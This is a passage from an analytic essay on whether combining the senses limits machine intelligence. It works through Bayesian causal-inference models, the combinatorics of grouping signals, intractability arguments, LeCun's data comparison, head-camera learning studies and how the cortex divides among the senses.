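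The model also explains an odd result from an earlier experiment, in which people said whether a flash and a sound had one cause or two, and then pointed to the sound. When they said two, they tended to point too far away from the flash. This happened because hearing is noisy, and people were more likely to say "two" on trials where the noise made the sound seem further from the flash than it was. Models that only average the two senses, whatever the weights, predict that errors always go towards the flash.

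Judging one pair takes perhaps 50 arithmetic operations, so doing it a thousand times a second would take 50,000 FLOP/s. That is as little computation as anything in the previous section requires.

### Adding timing and number

Timing, like place, is a clue to whether two signals belong together. In the sound-induced flash illusion, people who see one flash while hearing two beeps often report two flashes. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number*, presented about two dozen students with up to two flashes and up to two beeps, and varied the delay between the first flash and the first beep. With one flash and two beeps, the students counted the flashes correctly 43% of the time when the flash and the first beep came together, and 78% when they came half a second apart.

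A model that used both the number and the timing of the flashes and beeps to judge whether they had a common source fitted these answers better than one that used number alone. Both fitted better than models that always merged the senses. The participants never judged timing directly, so Zhu and colleagues took the precision of people's timing from earlier research. The printed formula also contains an error. It divides by the product of two totals where it should divide by a single total, so it can give a probability greater than 1. If the analysis followed the printed formula, the comparison of models needs repeating. The drop in the illusion as the delay increased doesn't depend on the model.

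Accounting for timing adds little computation. For each possibility, the model multiplies how likely the numbers are by how likely the timing is, so a third clue, such as place, would add one multiplication. The difficulty comes from having more signals to sort.

### Where the brain does the sorting

Rohe and Noppeney (2015), in *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, looked for the steps of this calculation in the brain. They scanned five people locating bursts of noise and clouds of dots, each at one of four positions. From each person's answers, they calculated where that person would have placed the signals if the signals certainly came from separate sources, if they certainly came from one source, and after weighing the two possibilities. Then they tested which of these estimates best matched the activity in each brain area.

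The early visual and auditory areas mostly matched the separate estimates. The back of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal cortex, mostly matched the merged estimate, and the front matched the weighted one. However, no area held only one kind of estimate. The sample was also small, with only five people, and a model that never merged the senses explained 79% of the variation in their answers, close to the 82% that the causal inference model explained.

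A later experiment fits the same order of events. Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney (2019), in *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 23 people as they counted flashes or beeps. At first the activity reflected the number of flashes and the number of beeps separately. Between about 560 and 720 milliseconds after the sequence began, it showed the pattern that causal inference predicts, in which flashes and beeps affect each other mainly when their numbers are close.

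Nobody knows how neurons carry out the calculation. Liu, Huang and Zeng (2026), in *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration*, report that it is unclear whether any neurons represent the probability of a common source, or whether the right behaviour emerges from the network without such neurons. *Multisensory decisions from self to world* raises the more basic objection that the models start with a separate cue from each sense, while in the brain every such cue has already been influenced by the other senses. If so, the brain does not start with a fixed set of signals to sort.

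The scans suggest that the brain holds a merged estimate and separate ones at the same time. That is easy to imagine for two signals but much harder for ten, because the number of possible arrangements rises quickly with each added signal.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

Suppose a person hears a voice, sees a face and feels a hand on their shoulder. There are five ways to group these signals by the person they come from. All three may come from one person, each may come from a different person, or two may come from one person and the third from someone else, which can happen in three ways.

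Mathematicians call these counts the Bell numbers. There are 2 ways to group two signals, 5 ways to group three, 15 for four, 52 for five and 115,975 for ten. The numbers grow this fast because each new signal can join any existing group or start its own. At about 20 signals, each extra one multiplies the number of groupings by nine or ten.

A computer could in principle calculate the probability of every grouping, as Körding and colleagues' observer does for two. The table shows how long that would take at 10<sup>15</sup> groupings per second. This speed is generous because it uses all of Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain and allows only one operation per grouping.

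| Signals | Ways to group them | Time at 10<sup>15</sup> per second | Time at 10<sup>18</sup> per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115,975 | far less than a millionth of a second | even less |
| 21 | 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | half a second | half a millisecond |
| 24 | 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 7 minutes | half a second |
| 30 | 8.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 27 years | 10 days |

In one second, the first computer can handle 21 signals, and a computer a thousand times as fast can handle 24. Even the 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s that Colossus 2 could theoretically reach would be enough for only 27. Ten people at a party provide 20 signals if each has one face and one voice, and music or other sounds would add more.

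This is the best argument that faster processors are not enough. A tenfold error in Carlsmith's estimate would delay developers by only a year or two, but if a machine has to check every grouping of its signals, even a thousandfold increase in speed would let it handle only three more.

### A long list isn't always a hard problem

The argument assumes that the computer has to go through the whole list, but often it doesn't. There are an enormous number of possible routes across a city, yet a phone finds the shortest one in moments because it can rule out most of them without checking them individually.

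Signals can sometimes be matched without checking every possible pairing. Suppose 20 people are talking on a video call, all of them on screen, and a computer has a score for how well each voice fits each face. There are 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to pair the voices with the faces, and checking them all at 10<sup>15</sup> per second would take about 40 minutes. But if the best pairing is the one with the highest total score, the Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s, finds it in a number of steps roughly proportional to 20³, or 8,000.

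A third sense can remove this advantage. If the computer also has to match each pair with one of 20 scents, and the best answer depends on how well all three fit together, the problem becomes three-dimensional matching, one of the first problems that computer scientists proved to be NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a method that is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The more general problem of grouping any number of signals, given evidence for and against each pair belonging together, is also NP-hard. These results give the view some support, but they concern the hardest cases of these problems, and they don't follow from the length of the list.

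A recent experiment with artificial networks shows how misleading the length of the list can be. *Fusing multisensory signals across channels and time* (Anil, Goodman and Ghosh, 2025) describes a task in which a predator has to work out whether its prey is going left or right. The prey gives off useful signals only in bursts, which take up about 4% of the time. The predator has two sensory channels, each of which indicates left, right or neither at every moment. During a burst, a channel is right 45% of the time and wrong 1% of the time. Between bursts it carries only noise, with left and right equally common. The predator should therefore give a signal more weight if the previous ones suggest that a burst is under way.

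The exact Bayesian answer requires adding up the probabilities of every possible history of when each burst started and how long it lasted. Anil and colleagues count (2 + *L*)<sup>*n*</sup> terms in this sum, where *n* is the number of moments and *L* is the maximum burst length. If bursts can last up to eight moments, the sum for 20 moments has 10<sup>20</sup> terms. Anil and colleagues call the calculation intractable, and Ghosh and Butler cite the task as already too complex for Bayesian models.

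Simple models still did well on it. One with 729 learned parameters, which processed three moments at a time, was about as accurate as a recurrent network with 10,903, which carries a memory of earlier moments. Ghosh and Butler put more weight on the recurrent network's advantage, but in both accounts small models perform reasonably well without the exact answer.

Computing the exact answer also takes far fewer steps than there are histories. The past affects what the prey will do next only through how much longer the current burst will last. A program can keep nine probabilities for each direction, one for every remaining length from zero to eight, and update them at each moment. Two histories that leave the same time remaining can share an entry, so the program never has to list them separately. This is the forward algorithm, which engineers used for decades in speech recognition. It gives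 the exact sum for 20 moments in thousands of operations instead of 10<sup>20</sup>.

The predator-prey task is therefore weak evidence that brains or networks can solve intractable problems, because the task doesn't appear to be intractable. It is better evidence that a problem that seems hopeless to solve by listing every possibility can be easy to solve by exploiting its structure.

### Whether approximation helps

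The usual answer to the NP-hard cases is that the grouping doesn't have to be perfect. A guest who matches 18 of 20 voices correctly is doing very well. Liu and colleagues mention sampling, in which a brain or computer tries only some of the more plausible arrangements, and suggest that this may work better as the number of possibilities grows.

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij answered this argument in their 2011 paper "Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure". They argued that approximating an answer can be as hard as finding it. For Bayesian inference in general, a method that always came close to the right probability would have to solve an NP-hard problem. Sampling works if there are hints about where to look. If there is one good grouping among 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> bad ones that all look alike, a program that tries a million groupings will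 almost certainly miss it.

They are right that "the brain approximates" doesn't explain anything unless we also say what makes the approximation good enough. They recommend finding restrictions that make a problem manageable, for example that only a few signals are ever close enough to confuse with one another. But once such a restriction is in place, their result about inference in general no longer applies, and the real world quite likely supplies many such restrictions. Voices and faces don't come in the arrangements that make grouping hardest, because nobody arranged them to be hard to group.

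### The claimed proof about learning

A more ambitious argument is about learning instead of perception. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij and five colleagues claim to prove that creating human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable. If they are right, a machine might be able to run the brain's shortcuts but never learn them. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, restates the proof and argues that it fails.

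In the proof, a hypothetical engineer has a supply of examples, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than a set limit, that chooses suitable behaviour more often than chance. If two out of ten possible actions would suit a situation, picking at random works 20% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better.

The next step is to show that a quick solution to the engineer's problem would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem computer scientists already know to be intractable. In Perfect-vs-Chance, someone receives strings of ones and zeros, each labeled one or zero. Either some short program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to determine which. Anyone who could solve the engineer's problem quickly could use the same method on these strings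 and check whether the resulting program beat chance. Perfect-vs-Chance has no quick solution, so according to the proof, learning to behave like a person has none either.

Guerzhoy objects that the two problems use different kinds of data. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the engineer's method would have to work on any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including ones whose labels come from a cryptographic scrambling function designed to be unpredictable. To imitate people, it only has to work on human behaviour, which is highly structured; a record of chess moves, for instance, follows the rules of chess. The proof establishes that no method can learn *everything* quickly, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

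He also points out that the proof would work just as well for labelling photographs. If we replace "situation" with "picture" and "behaviour" with "label", the proof seems to show that no machine can learn to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, although neural networks have been doing so since 2012. It would even show that a machine can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

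A defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour includes some of the unlearnable cases, because people can carry out algorithms and some algorithms scramble their input beyond recovery. Guerzhoy replies that people can't do much of this in their heads, so they write down the intermediate steps. The task might be easy for a machine that saw those steps. Without them it might fail, but being unable to guess the output of a secret code doesn't show that a machine lacks human-like intelligence.

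The reply succeeds against the proof, though it doesn't show that human behaviour is learnable. Guerzhoy says explicitly that he hasn't proved the opposite claim. (Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also conclude that human-level machine intelligence is impossible, but on the grounds that no model can capture systems as complex as people, which is a different argument.)

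### Brains face the same growth

The main problem for this view is that people sort signals too. A brain has a limited number of parts, and the Bell numbers grow just as fast for a brain as for a computer. At the top of Carlsmith's range, 10<sup>15</sup> signals reach the brain's synapses each second. Even if each of those could check a different grouping, the brain could get through all the groupings of at most 21 sensory signals in a second. It also seems to finish in well under a second, and even a neuron firing 1,000 times a second fires only 500 times in half a second.

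So the brain can't be checking every grouping. Either its sorting task is easier than the general problem, or it makes some mistakes. In both cases a machine can do the same, unless brains can do something no computer can, and these experiments give no evidence of that.

It is easy to think of shortcuts. Suppose that 21 signals come from seven directions at least 25° apart, three from each. In the earlier example, a flash and a sound that far apart had only a 6% chance of sharing a source. A listener who treats that chance as zero can sort each direction separately. Three signals can be grouped in five ways, so the seven directions leave 35 groupings to check, few enough for any computer, instead of 4.7 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The listener will sometimes be wrong, for instance when an echo makes a voice seem to come from across the room.

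A guest who only wants to follow one friend can do even less work. The guest only has to decide whether each signal belongs to the friend, so 20 signals take 20 decisions. Most of those decisions are easy if the guest already knows the friend's voice.

The ventriloquist effect doesn't prove that the brain takes shortcuts. An ideal observer who considered both possibilities, that the voice came from the moving mouth and that it came from somewhere else, would make the same mistake, because a voice that seems to come from near a moving mouth usually does belong to it. To show that the brain uses a shortcut, experimenters would have to find errors that an ideal observer wouldn't make, and those should be easiest to find in scenes with many signals. The experiments on causal inference described here used two signals at a time, which is too few to need a shortcut.

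Defenders of the view can still reasonably argue that a shortcut may be very hard to find, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to search and engineers may not find the same tricks. But there is some evidence against this. Ghosh and Butler report that simple feedforward networks, in which signals travel in only one direction, have learned causal inference from training alone. Without being designed to, some units in these networks came to prefer the same direction of movement in both senses, and others came to prefer opposite directions, as some neurons in monkeys do. When researchers disabled units of each kind, they found that both kinds contributed to judging whether the signals had a common source. These tasks again had only two signals, so they show that training can find a way to do causal inference, but not that it can find one that works with many signals.

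They can also say that the brain's shortcuts may take an enormous amount of computation. That could be true, since a method can avoid checking every grouping and still require a lot of work. But if the amount is large but finite, sorting signals is no longer hard in principle, and faster processors would help after all.

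## The view that machines lack sensory experience, not speed

By the time children start school, they have dropped, chewed, stacked and spilled thousands of things and have a good idea of how objects behave. On this view, machines fall short of people because they have had no such experience, and faster processors won't supply it.

Moravec helped start this line of thought, although he believed that speed was the main limit. His paradox is that perceiving and moving are harder to engineer than reasoning. He explained it by pointing out that evolution has been refining animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years. Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022), in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, quote him calling abstract thought "a new trick, perhaps less than 100 thousand years old". Evolution has had little time to improve it, so a machine doesn't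 have to be very good at it to match a person.

Moravec also made a stronger claim, that abstract thought works only because much older knowledge of how to perceive and move supports it. The evidence for the paradox fits this claim poorly. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun pointed out in July 2026 that language models pass exams, while no machine can do what a house cat does. The paradox predicts this, but if reasoning depended on skill at perceiving and moving, a machine with less of that skill than a cat shouldn't be able to pass exams. A defender can reply that exams test only a shallow kind of reasoning, or that language models learn people's knowledge of the physical world second-hand from text.

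### A Turing test for animals

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Zador and his 26 co-authors, who include LeCun, Pouget, Sejnowski and Körding, think this tests the wrong thing, because people are easily tricked into seeing intelligence in anything that talks. They propose an embodied Turing test, which an artificial animal passes if its behaviour can't be distinguished from the living animal's. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. The animal could be a robot or a simulated body in a simulated world.

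They point out that computers could beat anyone at chess, but no machine could walk to a shelf, take down a chessboard and pieces, set them up and move the pieces through a game. They also worry about situations a machine has never met. A self-driving car that has learned to avoid crates falling off trucks might swerve just as hard to avoid an empty plastic bag, because it has no general knowledge of bags.

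Zador and colleagues would first build systems that match simple animals such as worms and flies, then fish, rodents and primates. The first skill is moving towards food and away from danger. Later ones include combining sight with smell, finding the way back to a place and handling objects precisely. Because all animals share many of these skills, Zador and colleagues expect a system that matches one species to adapt fairly easily to others. They also argue that matching animals is most of the work of building human-level intelligence, and that the remaining step to human abilities would be much smaller.

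That last inference is doubtful. Evolution added abstract thought quickly to an animal that could already see, climb and handle things, but engineers can develop these abilities in a different order, so we can't infer from evolution's timing how long each will take them. The argument is more convincing if human-level intelligence has to include physical work, as Dettmers insists, than if it means doing what a person can do at a desk.

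In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Bing Brunton argues that a body's mechanics do some of the work that the brain would otherwise have to do, and that animals control themselves partly through constant feedback from the world. She also argues that a body may be necessary for intelligence, because every system we agree is intelligent has one. This is weak evidence, because every such system is also made of living cells, and few people who build AI conclude that cells are necessary.

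### LeCun's comparison of a child with a language model

LeCun quantifies the argument about experience. He helped invent the convolutional networks described earlier and spent 12 years at Meta, which he left in November 2025 to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) Labs. In Fortune (2025), he describes Silicon Valley as "completely hypnotized" by generative models. He said in an April 2026 lecture that machines' skill with language fools people into thinking the machines are smart, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

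In the July 2026 version of his comparison, all the text on the internet comes to about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, and a four-year-old has taken in about the same amount through vision alone. (A byte is eight bits.) An article on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, gives the arithmetic from an earlier interview. A child has been awake for about 16,000 hours by the age of four, and the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes per second. That is one byte per second for each of their roughly two million fibres:

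16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10<sup>6</sup> bytes = 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes

LeCun assumes the language model is trained on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) at three bytes each, or 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> to 9 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, so the two totals are about equal. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.

The comparison is a good answer to people who say that children learn from far less data than machines do. It doesn't show that the child needs all this data, or that a machine can't get what it needs from text. It also counts only vision. Adding hearing and touch would make the child's total larger, but LeCun's argument doesn't depend on the child combining the senses.

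The comparison also wrongly treats a byte reaching the brain from the eyes as worth as much as a byte of text. If the two were equal, a person could read all that text in four years. LeCun says it would take about 400,000 years, and IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* gives his estimate as half a million. A reader's optic nerves carry 2 million bytes per second, but the reader gets only a few dozen letters per second from them.

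### What LeCun wants to build

LeCun doesn't think training today's language models on video is the answer. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he explains that a language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the list of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do this for every possible next frame of a video. If the camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't show exactly what will come into view, and a program that has to predict every pixel tends to produce a blurry average.

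His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns a piece of video into a shorter, more abstract description. A second network predicts the description of a missing or later piece, and the developers train both together. When someone drops a bottle, the system should predict that the bottle will fall and perhaps splash, but it doesn't have to predict each droplet. The training has to keep the encoder from learning to give everything the same description, which would make prediction easy but useless.

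The goal is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. A machine with a good world model could plan by testing actions in the model until it found a sequence that led to the desired result. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes the summary of V-JEPA 2, a video model that LeCun's group at Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video and a small amount of data from robots.

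In September 2026, Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* reported that LeCun had again said language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, and had presented JEPA as a more complete approach. So he believes that machines lack both sensory experience and a good way of learning from it. If he is right that they lack a good way of learning, giving today's systems more sensory data won't be enough.

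### A billion bits in and ten bits out

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that the human senses gather about 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second, but that human behaviour expresses only about 10 bits per second.

The larger figure comes from the cones, the cells in the eye that do almost all the work of everyday vision. A cone's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, with random variation of about 1 millivolt, so it can signal about 100 distinguishable levels. It can change about 20 times per second. A standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives

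20 × log<sub>2</sub>(100²) ≈ 270 bits per second

and the 6 million cones in one eye can together carry about 1.6 × 10<sup>9</sup> bits per second. The retina has already compressed this by the time it reaches the optic nerve. If each of a million fibres fires 50 times per second, which takes a very strong stimulus, and each pulse carries about 2 bits, one nerve carries 10<sup>8</sup> bits per second. LeCun's figure works out at 8 × 10<sup>6</sup> per nerve, well below that maximum.

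The smaller figure comes from tasks in which it is clear which actions are correct. A skilled typist copies 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. Because English is so predictable, each character carries only about 1 bit of information, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits per second. Slight variations in how hard the typist hits the keys don't count because they don't affect the task.

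Typing might be slow only because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also look at contests that separate taking information in from acting on it. In one, players study a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards corresponds to about 18 bits per second. Rates for speech, reading and recognising objects are somewhat higher, up to about 50 bits per second, but still tiny compared with a billion.

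The table applies these rates to LeCun's 16,000 hours.

| Where the rate comes from | Bits per second | Total by age four | Compared with 10<sup>14</sup> bytes of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones, in round numbers | 10<sup>9</sup> | 7.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes | 72 times as much |
| Both optic nerves at their maximum | 2 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes | 14 times as much |
| Both optic nerves, according to LeCun | 1.6 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes | about the same |
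| Behaviour | 10 | 72 million bytes | less than a millionth |

The last row is a little unfair to the child, because it removes the redundancy from experience but not from text. If a token has about five characters and each character carries 1 bit of information, 20 trillion tokens contain about 1.25 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which is still about 170,000 times the child's 72 megabytes.

The argument therefore depends on which rate is used. The child has had as much data as the language model at LeCun's rate but almost none at the behavioural rate, in which case the question is how people learn so much from so little data.

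### Which rate matters for learning

Neither rate measures how much data a learner needs. Estimating how often a bent coin lands heads, to within one percentage point, takes about 10,000 tosses, but the answer fits in 7 bits. The 72 megabytes are more like the answer and the 10<sup>14</sup> bytes are more like the tosses, so a child might need to see a great deal even if it keeps very little of it.

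Zheng and Meister consider the objection that people learn unconsciously from far more than they can report. In one experiment they discuss, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and the wiring of their visual cortex partly changed to match. The edges they saw covered a range of about 40 degrees, allowing for tilts of the head, instead of the usual 180. Learning this perfectly takes only log<sub>2</sub>(180/40), or about 2 bits. The number is small because the statistics of a scene are much the same everywhere in view, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each point.

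This works for the direction of edges, but it is a poor guide to everything else a child learns by looking. Faces, tools and the way milk spreads across a table can't be summed up by one range of angles. Again, this approach measures the size of what the kitten learned, not how many things it had to see to learn it.

LeCun accepts that what a child sees is highly redundant. If a child looks at a cup for a minute, the optic nerves carry 120 million bytes at the rate he uses, but hardly any of the information after the first second is new. This makes 10<sup>14</sup> bytes a large overestimate of how much there is to learn. But a system that learns by prediction needs some redundancy, because without any, it couldn't use earlier input to predict what comes next.

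Repetition may even be useful, because a child who turns over one cup a hundred times sees how different the same cup can look. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) investigates whether infants' repeated views of the same objects explain how they learn categories from few examples. To collect those views, parents put a 22-gram camera on the child's forehead and recorded six to eight hours of daily life.

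### Models trained on what children see

Researchers can test the argument about experience more directly by training models on recordings from such cameras. One widely used collection, SAYCam, recorded three children for roughly two hours a week from about 6 to 32 months of age. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) reports that it totals 478 hours and that most of the speech is caregivers giving simple instructions and descriptions. A newer collection, BabyView, has more than 800 hours from 31 children, but that is still only about 5% of the time one child spends awake by age four.

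Early results were encouraging. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a model on 61 hours of recordings from a single child, and it learned to connect some words with the right objects (described in Lin, Rust and colleagues, *EgoBabyVLM*, 2026). *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much speech for training, which let researchers repeat the experiment with all three children.

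In a harder test, Lin and colleagues trained two kinds of model, one that learns to match pictures with words and one that learns to write captions. They trained both kinds on 863 hours of BabyView and on three other collections of similar size: video from cameras worn by adults, instructional videos, and pictures with captions. They then tested the models on nouns, adjectives and grammar, using words from each model's own training data. Guessing would score 50%.

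| Training data | Match between words and pictures (0 to 1) | Matching model | Captioning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's cameras | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Adults' cameras | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned pictures | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

The first column of numbers measures how much better the words fit the pictures they came with than pictures chosen at random. For children's video it is close to zero, because people talk about what they did yesterday or are about to do, and a parent who says "cup" may be standing behind the child. To check that this mismatch was the problem, Lin and colleagues shuffled the captions. The matching model's score fell to chance when every caption was on the wrong picture, but it was still 61.2% when three-quarters of them were. A model can therefore learn from a mostly mismatched collection,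 as long as enough of the captions are right.

These models had the kind of experience that machines supposedly lack and learned almost nothing about language from it. Existing models trained on much larger collections from the web scored 79% to 93% on the same test. A defender of this view can fairly say that 863 hours is too little, and that a child also has clues that a recording doesn't make obvious, such as where a parent is looking or pointing. Lin and colleagues think models will need to use clues like these, and to link words with actions and earlier events.

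Knowledge of objects is a fairer test of LeCun's argument, because it doesn't depend on speech. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, trained a JEPA model for video on SAYCam. They showed it pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, such as one where an object vanishes behind a screen. The model passes if its predictions are further off for the impossible video. It was right 50% of the time, which is chance, while people score about 96%.

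More video didn't help. V-JEPA 2 scored 52%, even though its training data included over 1.73 million hours of video, more than 100 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. Infants under one already show some understanding that hidden objects still exist. LeCun said in July 2026 that AMI's video models can spot impossible events. This may be true of newer models or easier tests, since models did much better on earlier tests. But the experiment is strong evidence that the amount of visual experience isn't what held back the models it tested.

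Another way of learning from similar data has done better on other tasks. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) describes a model trained only on 868 hours of BabyView, about three months of waking life. The model learns to predict how a scene will change, including in response to a stand-in for an action. It performed about as well on a range of visual tasks as leading models trained for those tasks, even though it had no task-specific training. If this holds up, a few months of a child's view contains a lot of information that earlier methods failed to extract.

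Some researchers doubt that we can learn anything about children from such models. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026) cites an objection by Bowers that the training differs too much from the way children learn. For example, developers usually train a model on the same recordings many times, while a child lives each moment once. The paper also reports that models trained on the video only once, with a small memory for earlier frames, can do almost as well on visual tasks as models trained the usual way. This difference may therefore not matter much, at least for vision.

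### Whether a second sense saves data

A second sense could reduce the data a learner needs by correcting the first. Without an adult supplying the answer, a child who sees a ball bounce and hears the thud learns exactly when it touched the floor, and a child who reaches for a cup learns whether it was as near as it looked.

The head-camera studies give this view little support so far. Lin and colleagues tested their models on vision alone and on language alone, before and after training on both together. For models trained on children's video, the language score fell from 72.4% to 71.4% with the matching method and from 58.8% to 54.6% with the captioning method. Vision scores improved little or not at all, and object recognition often got worse. But the language in these experiments was a written transcript, so the models never combined sight with sound. The results are evidence about current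 methods for joining pictures to text, and only indirect evidence about the senses.

Su and colleagues suggest that movement may be the missing ingredient. A child knows when its own head has turned, so it can tell whether the room moved or only its view of the room changed. The BabyView cameras also recorded motion, so some of the data needed to test this already exists. Researchers could train the same model with and without the motion signal, or with and without the sound, and compare how many hours it needed to reach the same score. If adding a sense cut the hours tenfold, combining the senses would matter a great deal for learning, even if it took very little computation.

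### What evolution supplies in advance

Zador and colleagues argue that animals are born with most of the skills they need or can pick them up quickly. As Moravec pointed out, the size of the genome limits how much they can inherit. Zheng and Meister put the limit for humans at about 0.8 gigabytes, counting 2 bits for each of the genome's 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> bases.

Whether that is a lot again depends on which rate is used. It is about 11 times the 72 megabytes of experience calculated at the behavioural rate, but about 1/140,000 of LeCun's total.

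The retina shows how a small genome can specify a large neural circuit. Its many millions of neurons come in only about 100 types, and each type repeats the same wiring across the whole field of view. Engineers copied this repetition in convolutional networks, which reuse their filters and so have far fewer parameters to learn. It took people minutes to give a machine a design that evolution had taken ages to find, and the machine needed no extra experience to get it.

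Evolution may also supply the urge to seek the right experience. LeCun describes eight-month-olds in highchairs who throw one toy after another on the floor and watch them fall. By about ten months, infants expect unsupported objects to drop, and a helium balloon fascinates them. He sees the throwing as a form of curiosity, in which children try the actions whose results they are least sure of. A model trained on a recording of this gets the same images, but it can't throw another toy to test its prediction.

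## How much of the brain's work goes into combining the senses

Nobody has measured how much of the brain's computation goes into combining the senses, which makes it harder to choose among these views. But neuroscientists have measured how much of the cortex responds mainly to each sense, how many neurons respond to more than one, and how much energy the brain uses. These figures limit what the answer could be.

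### How the cortex divides among the senses

Van Essen's *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex* estimates how much of the cortex's surface each sense dominates, based on the right hemispheres of one macaque and one person.

| Main function | Macaque | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 52% | 27% |
| Touch and other body senses | 10% | 7% |
| Hearing | 3% | 8% |
| Movement | 8% | 7% |
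| Smell | 1% | no separate figure |
| Everything else | 25% | 51% |

Vision takes up about half as large a share of the cortex in people as in macaques. The difference is greater for the primary visual cortex, which covers 13% of the cortex in macaques and 2.2% in people. The human figures are provisional because Van Essen plotted results from several brain-scanning studies onto a single person's brain.

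The table has no row for combining the senses, because Van Essen assigned each area to its dominant function. For example, he counts the ventral intraparietal area as visual, although it also responds strongly to touch. So some of the tissue that combines the senses is in the 52% of macaque cortex he counts as visual, and some is probably in the remaining 25%, which he describes as mostly cognitive or emotional. He also warns that functions mix along the borders between regions.

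Cortical surface area is only a rough guide to how much work a sense involves. Hutmacher (2019), in *Why Is There So Much More Research on Vision*, points out that people have four kinds of receptor for vision (rods and three kinds of cone) but several hundred for smell. By that measure smell is the more complicated sense, yet it takes up 1% of the macaque's cortex.

Sereno, Sood and Huang give a more detailed map of the human brain in *Topological maps and brain computations from low to high*. They scanned people as they watched a wedge rotate around a screen, listened to sounds that rose or fell in pitch, or moved one body part after another from face to foot. They looked for areas laid out like maps, in which neighbouring points respond to neighbouring places in view, neighbouring pitches or neighbouring body parts. They found 117 in each hemisphere: 57 for vision, 34 for hearing, 20 for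 touch and 6 for movement.

Together these areas cover 47% of the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex. This is close to the 49% total from Van Essen's human figures for vision, hearing, touch and movement. The number of areas, however, is a poor guide to each sense's share of the surface. Hearing has 29% of the mapped areas but, on Van Essen's figures, only about 16% of the surface these four functions occupy, because auditory areas tend to be small.

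### Counting only the areas that two senses drive

Sereno and colleagues label seven of their 117 areas as multisensory. Five respond to vision and touch, one to hearing and touch, and one to all three. If these seven are of average size, they cover

7/117 × 47% ≈ 2.8%

of the neocortex.

The ventral intraparietal area is a good example of a region that combines the senses. Its neurons respond strongly both to touch on part of the face and to the sight of something near that part. *Multisensory maps in parietal cortex* (Sereno and Huang, 2014) reports that when a monkey turns its eyes, most of these neurons partly or fully shift the patch of the visual scene they respond to, to keep it lined up with the face. The patch of skin they respond to doesn't move. Electrical stimulation of the area makes the animal defend itself, so the area probably helps protect the face from approaching objects.

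The figure of 2.8% is probably too low. Sereno and colleagues expect that stimulating more of the skin would have revealed more overlap between vision and touch, and they included some small overlaps in areas they assigned to one sense. They also didn't map taste, smell or balance. The 53% of the neocortex without maps could contain much more tissue that two senses drive strongly. As a guess, tripling the figure to allow for these omissions would give about 8%.

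### Counting every area that a second sense affects

In "Is neocortex essentially multisensory?" (2006), the neuroscientists Asif Ghazanfar and Charles Schroeder argued that most, and possibly all, of the neocortex is multisensory.

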